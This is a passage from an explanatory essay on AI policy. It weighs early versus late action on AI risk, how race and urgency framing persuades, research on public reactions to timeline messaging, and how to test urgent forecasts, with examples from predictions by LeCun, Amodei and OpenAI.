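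False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. In January 2026 Amodei blamed part of the backlash against AI safety on people who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Mowshowitz thinks this is unfair to people who were simply more worried than Amodei. More than a thousand AI employees still signed the 2026 letter after the 2023 call for a pause, so an early warning doesn't always make people ignore later ones. It is also hard to know afterwards whether an alarm was false. If companies slow down and nothing terrible happens, the slowdown may have worked or there may have been no danger.

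### Mistakes that people can undo

Much of the case for early action is that governments can let AI speed up again if they slow it down too early, but may never get another chance if they act too late. By this argument, they should accept a fairly high risk of acting too early.

The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how easily the early action can be reversed. Suppose an unnecessary year of slower progress does 1 unit of harm, and a catastrophe that the slowdown would have prevented does 50. Slowing down is then worthwhile if the catastrophe is more than 2% likely. But if the rules that slow progress can't be repealed and last ten years, they do 10 units of harm and the threshold rises to 20%. If they also have only a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe, the threshold rises to 40%.

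Rules often outlast the emergency that produced them. Governments restricted liquids in hand luggage after police uncovered a bomb plot in August 2006, and most airports were still enforcing the limits more than fifteen years later. An agency set up to monitor AI chips would have staff and a budget to defend, and the companies that already had licences might want to keep others out. Some harms from delay are permanent. Lifting a pause doesn't bring back people who died waiting for a cure, and a country that has lost its lead may not recover it.

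The asymmetry therefore supports early measures much more strongly when they are easy to reverse. A government can stop collecting reports from AI companies with little lasting harm, and a stock of vaccines creates no further obligations. An international system for inspecting computers would be much harder to dismantle. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges, which avoids most of the harm of acting too early. But this approach requires someone to notice the evidence in time, and in Burtsev's model, AI could begin to amplify its own progress before anyone sees that progress speed up.

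Another way to make an early mistake less harmful is to give each limit an expiry date. A speed limit that lapses after two years unless legislators renew it can't become permanent just because nobody repeals it. But if AI research were automated in the third year, the limit would come up for renewal just before it was needed, and legislators who had seen two uneventful years might let it lapse.

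## How urgency persuades, and how to test an urgent claim

A legislator deciding whether to renew a limit on AI will hear from many people who say that time is short. Some of them may be right, but a deadline can change how people weigh an argument even when nobody has checked whether it is real.

### What a deadline does to an argument

The claim that the United States must build AGI before China does sets a deadline, though a vague one, since nobody knows when China would finish. It assumes that somebody will build AGI, so the only open question is who. That makes winning and losing seem like the only options and hides others, such as a joint limit or building more specialised systems instead. The claim also favours people who can act within days, such as presidents and chief executives, over legislatures, courts and regulators.

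The American government's July 2025 action plan, "Winning the AI Race", follows this pattern. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the government now treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. A finish line is hard to define for a technology with thousands of uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that, for much the same reason, scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an "arms race".

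AGI gives the AI race a finish line. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that researchers should stop using AGI as their guiding goal. They describe six obstacles to choosing good research goals and think talk of AGI makes each one worse. They would prefer many specific goals. For example, a hospital could test whether a tool detects sepsis earlier, and countries wouldn't need to race each other to do that. Specific goals would make progress easier to judge, but they wouldn't stop a company that wants to build AGI.

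Political scientists use the term *securitisation* when leaders present an issue as a threat to the nation's survival and so win support for measures that people would otherwise debate at length. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) found that securitisation largely explains the talk of an AI cold war. In the United States, one result is an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. But securitisation describes how people treat an issue, so a threat can be real even when politicians exploit it.

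Talk of a race can also help to start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both the race and the rhetoric could lead developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real events, such as China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more critical. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him calling the story of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks the story could become self-fulfilling, and Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that China may feel compelled to race if it takes hold.

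*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a fuller case for "fiction", which is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Transformer adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. The evidence supports "exaggerated" better than "fiction", at least for the companies.

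Officials and advisers have also used the race story to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while some of President Trump's advisers have used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible, so that other countries come to depend on it. The policies differ mainly in their assumptions about timelines. Chips are too dangerous to sell if AGI is close and the winner takes everything, but market share matters more if AGI is far away. A politician who says only that America must win the race therefore leaves out the assumption needed to choose between these policies.

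People who want to stop AI and people who want to stop regulation can sound alike. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide moratorium with a warning from the investor Peter Thiel that fear of AGI is paving the way for global tyranny. Both describe a final catastrophe and something that must hold it back. The resemblance is a reason to check both arguments closely, but it doesn't make them equally good or bad.

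### What audiences do with it

Advocates often assume that a nearer deadline will worry people more, but hardly anyone has tested this. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested it on 2,440 American adults in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group got no date.

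UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that reading any of the three forecasts made people somewhat more worried about unemployment caused by technology. But the earlier dates generally didn't worry people more than the later ones, and they didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. The researchers suggest that people may have found that date more believable.

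If that explanation is right, a deadline can be too close to persuade anyone. But the study took place in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away and few people had seen an AI do a whole day's work. People who now use coding agents might react differently to a date two years ahead. The study was also about jobs, so it is weak evidence of how people respond to a deadline for human extinction.

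Researchers know more about whether warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. The 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that images of an all-powerful machine help technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the effect on individuals, with 10,800 participants in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

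The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Its participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

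So a few headlines probably don't make people forget about present harms. The experiments didn't test years of repeated headlines, and they can't show what governments do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if voters can worry about two dangers at once, a regulator with ten staff still has to choose which to investigate first.

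GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report from a research group on AI governance, describes an older experiment on race framing that used three short news articles. One urged heavy American investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other including an appeal to common humanity from Stephen Hawking. Participants then said whether America should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race.

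Most of the articles had little effect. The exception was the warning that quoted Musk, which reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead had no clear effect, but that doesn't show that race framing is harmless or useless. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment did not compare people who had heard of a race with people who hadn't.

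Campaigners have tested which warnings people find most compelling. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 18 messages on six themes to 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain their result by suggesting that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to dangers they have never experienced, but the test didn't examine any of these explanations. It also measured which message people preferred, and people can prefer a message that doesn't change their minds. Most of the team work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, but the result is awkward for campaigners who warn of extinction.

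Poll results about the AI race can depend on whether the question includes a trade-off. RAND, a research institute, asked Americans how important leadership in AI was to the national interest, without asking what they would give up for it. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that their views broadly matched the White House's race framing. But in an April 2026 poll described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These results are compatible, because someone can think leadership is important and still prefer stricter rules.

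*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters, who chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative, including no regulation and a ban. The Institute campaigns on AI policy, so its choice of questions deserves scrutiny, though it asked several of them in more than one form.

All of this research concerns the public, but lobbyists make the race argument mainly to officials. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." This is an informed observer's impression and may well be true, but the effect of urgency on officials is largely unmeasured because researchers can't easily run controlled experiments on them.

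### Who gains from urgency

AI developers can use urgency to ask for money, power stations and lighter rules. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. An official who looked into the claim about China concluded that it was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one for looser copyright limits on training data.

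Investors and chip companies have interests too. Shortly after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, which called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy, he started a fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology.

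Groups that warn about AI also need money, and donors give more readily when a danger seems close. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded research institutes and fellowships that helped shape American AI policy under Biden. It also gave $30 million to OpenAI and is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article on the race. *AI panic business model*, an opinion piece in Raconteur, calls fearmongering a feature of the AI business.

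Sceptics have a stake in the answer too. Someone who has spent years saying that AGI is far away would lose credibility if it came soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has campaigned against AI regulation, and the case for strict regulation is weaker if AGI is distant.

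A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. A roofer who says that a roof leaks would profit from the repair, and the homeowner should still look in the attic. The same reasoning works with numbers. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true, and a company would make it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false:

30% × 95% ÷ (30% × 95% + 70% × 90%) ≈ 31%

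Hearing the company make the claim should barely change how likely the listener thinks it is. It shouldn't lower that probability to zero, as people imply when they dismiss a warning as marketing.

A statement against the speaker's interest can be much better evidence. If a company would admit something 40% of the time when it is true but only 5% of the time when it is false, the same calculation raises the listener's confidence from 30% to 77%. For example, Anthropic admitted that its figure for lines of code was almost certainly an overstatement. But speakers often have several interests. A company that warns about its own product may invite regulation, but may also make the product sound impressive.

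Claims about the effects of urgency need the same care. Critics often say that talk of existential risk has increased the hype and investment around AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased interest in AI, which led to investment, which then made people more worried about AI. If so, talk of risk and investment would rise together even if the talk attracted none of the investment.

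### Six questions

Someone who hears an urgent claim about AI can't usually investigate the speaker's motives, but can ask six things about the claim itself:

1. What exactly does it predict, and by when?
2. What method produced the prediction?
3. How much uncertainty does the speaker admit?
4. What would have shown it wrong?
5. Would the advice change if the date moved by ten years?
6. Can people undo the action if the claim turns out to be wrong?

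A good answer to the first question includes a measure and a date. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast among the experts surveyed was that METR's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Anyone can compare that with METR's results. A claim like "AI will soon transform work" is so vague that its author can claim success whatever happens.

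Asking what would prove a claim wrong also helps show when critics have dismissed it too early. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI effectively proven wrong, but a forecast of AGI by 2028 can't fail before the end of 2028. Until then, the performance of new models can make the forecast more or less likely to come true.

The ten-year question shows which advice depends on when AGI arrives. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of today's AI, wrote in 2025 that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". He still wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot". He and someone who expects AGI in 2027 could support the same research programme. They would probably disagree about an emergency halt to AI training, which makes much less sense if AGI is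 20 years away.

How many of the six questions a claim must answer well depends on the measure it is used to justify. The forecast can be vague if the measure is cheap and easily reversed, such as a reporting rule, but it should have to meet a very high standard if the measure is a military attack on another country's data centres.

### Three predictions and who judged them

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a sceptical prediction to the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that people know an object on a table will move when someone pushes the table, but that no text explains this, and that even "GPT-5000" was "never gonna learn about this" from text.

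In March 2025, Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. In October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had set a goal of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026".

| Question | LeCun | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and date | Models trained on text will never learn this fact | 90% of code within six months, perhaps nearly all within twelve | A research intern within eleven months |
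| Method | Reasoning about what text contains | Judgement based on recent progress | An internal goal, with no published forecast behind it |
| Stated uncertainty | None about the conclusion | "I think" for the first part, "may" for the second | "We may totally fail at this goal" |
| What would show it wrong | One text-trained model that reliably gets such questions right | Unclear, because he didn't say whose code or how to count it | Unclear, because "intern" had no agreed test |
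| Effect of ten more years | "Never" becomes "not yet", which is a much weaker reason to abandon language models | A student could finish a programming degree and start a career | Governments would have time to build up oversight gradually |
| Can people undo the action? | Mostly, since a laboratory can change its research programme | Partly, since a company can rehire programmers but may lose their experience | Yes, if governments respond with reporting rules |

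LeCun's prediction was the easiest to test, because a single clear counterexample would refute it without an appointed judge. Within about a year, users had given his example to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model trained on text, and it correctly answered that the object would move with the table. OpenAI said the model's training data ended in 2021, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answer from the interview.

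LeCun's mistake was to assume that a model could learn a fact only if some text stated it. A model can also combine many texts that describe similar events. His broader view, that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, could still be correct, but this argument for it fails, even though he presented it as beyond doubt.

In October 2025, a month after the six months ran out, Amodei said his forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher, looked into the claim at the time and concluded that it was probably false on the most natural reading, though it might be true if the count included throwaway code.

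Anthropic's later figure, more than 80% in May 2026, supports Greenblatt. A company that had passed 90% would probably have said so. If Anthropic had not passed 90% by then, it was at least eight months late, and it had also not reached "essentially all" two months after the date given for that. Anthropic makes one of the leading coding tools, so most other companies were probably further behind.

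Still, the share had risen from almost nothing in little more than a year. Someone who dismissed the forecast and expected 20% by May 2026 would have been off by at least 60 percentage points, while Amodei was off by no more than 20. He was right about the direction and rough size of the change but wrong about the date. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what people used the forecast for. It could have helped a manager plan next year's training budget, but a manager who laid off most of the programmers in September 2025 would have acted too soon.

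OpenAI also judged whether it had met its own goal, announcing on 6 September 2026 that it had built the intern, by its own definition and measurements. Its agents still often needed human help, but so do human interns, and OpenAI had never promised that its agents wouldn't. Outsiders can't say that the company missed its goal, but they also can't say that it would have admitted missing it, because "intern" could describe a wide range of systems.

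A company's goal also differs from a forecast because the company can influence whether it is met. OpenAI could give its agents more computing power or choose easier tasks for them. The announcement still has some value, but meeting the goal would be weaker evidence that AI progress is predictable than a correct forecast by someone with no influence over the result.

In the same message, Altman set a second goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". There is still time to agree on what would count as meeting it. OpenAI could say now which kinds of research the system must do, how much human help it may have and how much the work may cost. Outside scientists could then give it research questions whose answers nobody has published, as Kirgis and colleagues did in their smaller experiment, and judge the results without knowing whether a person or a machine produced them.
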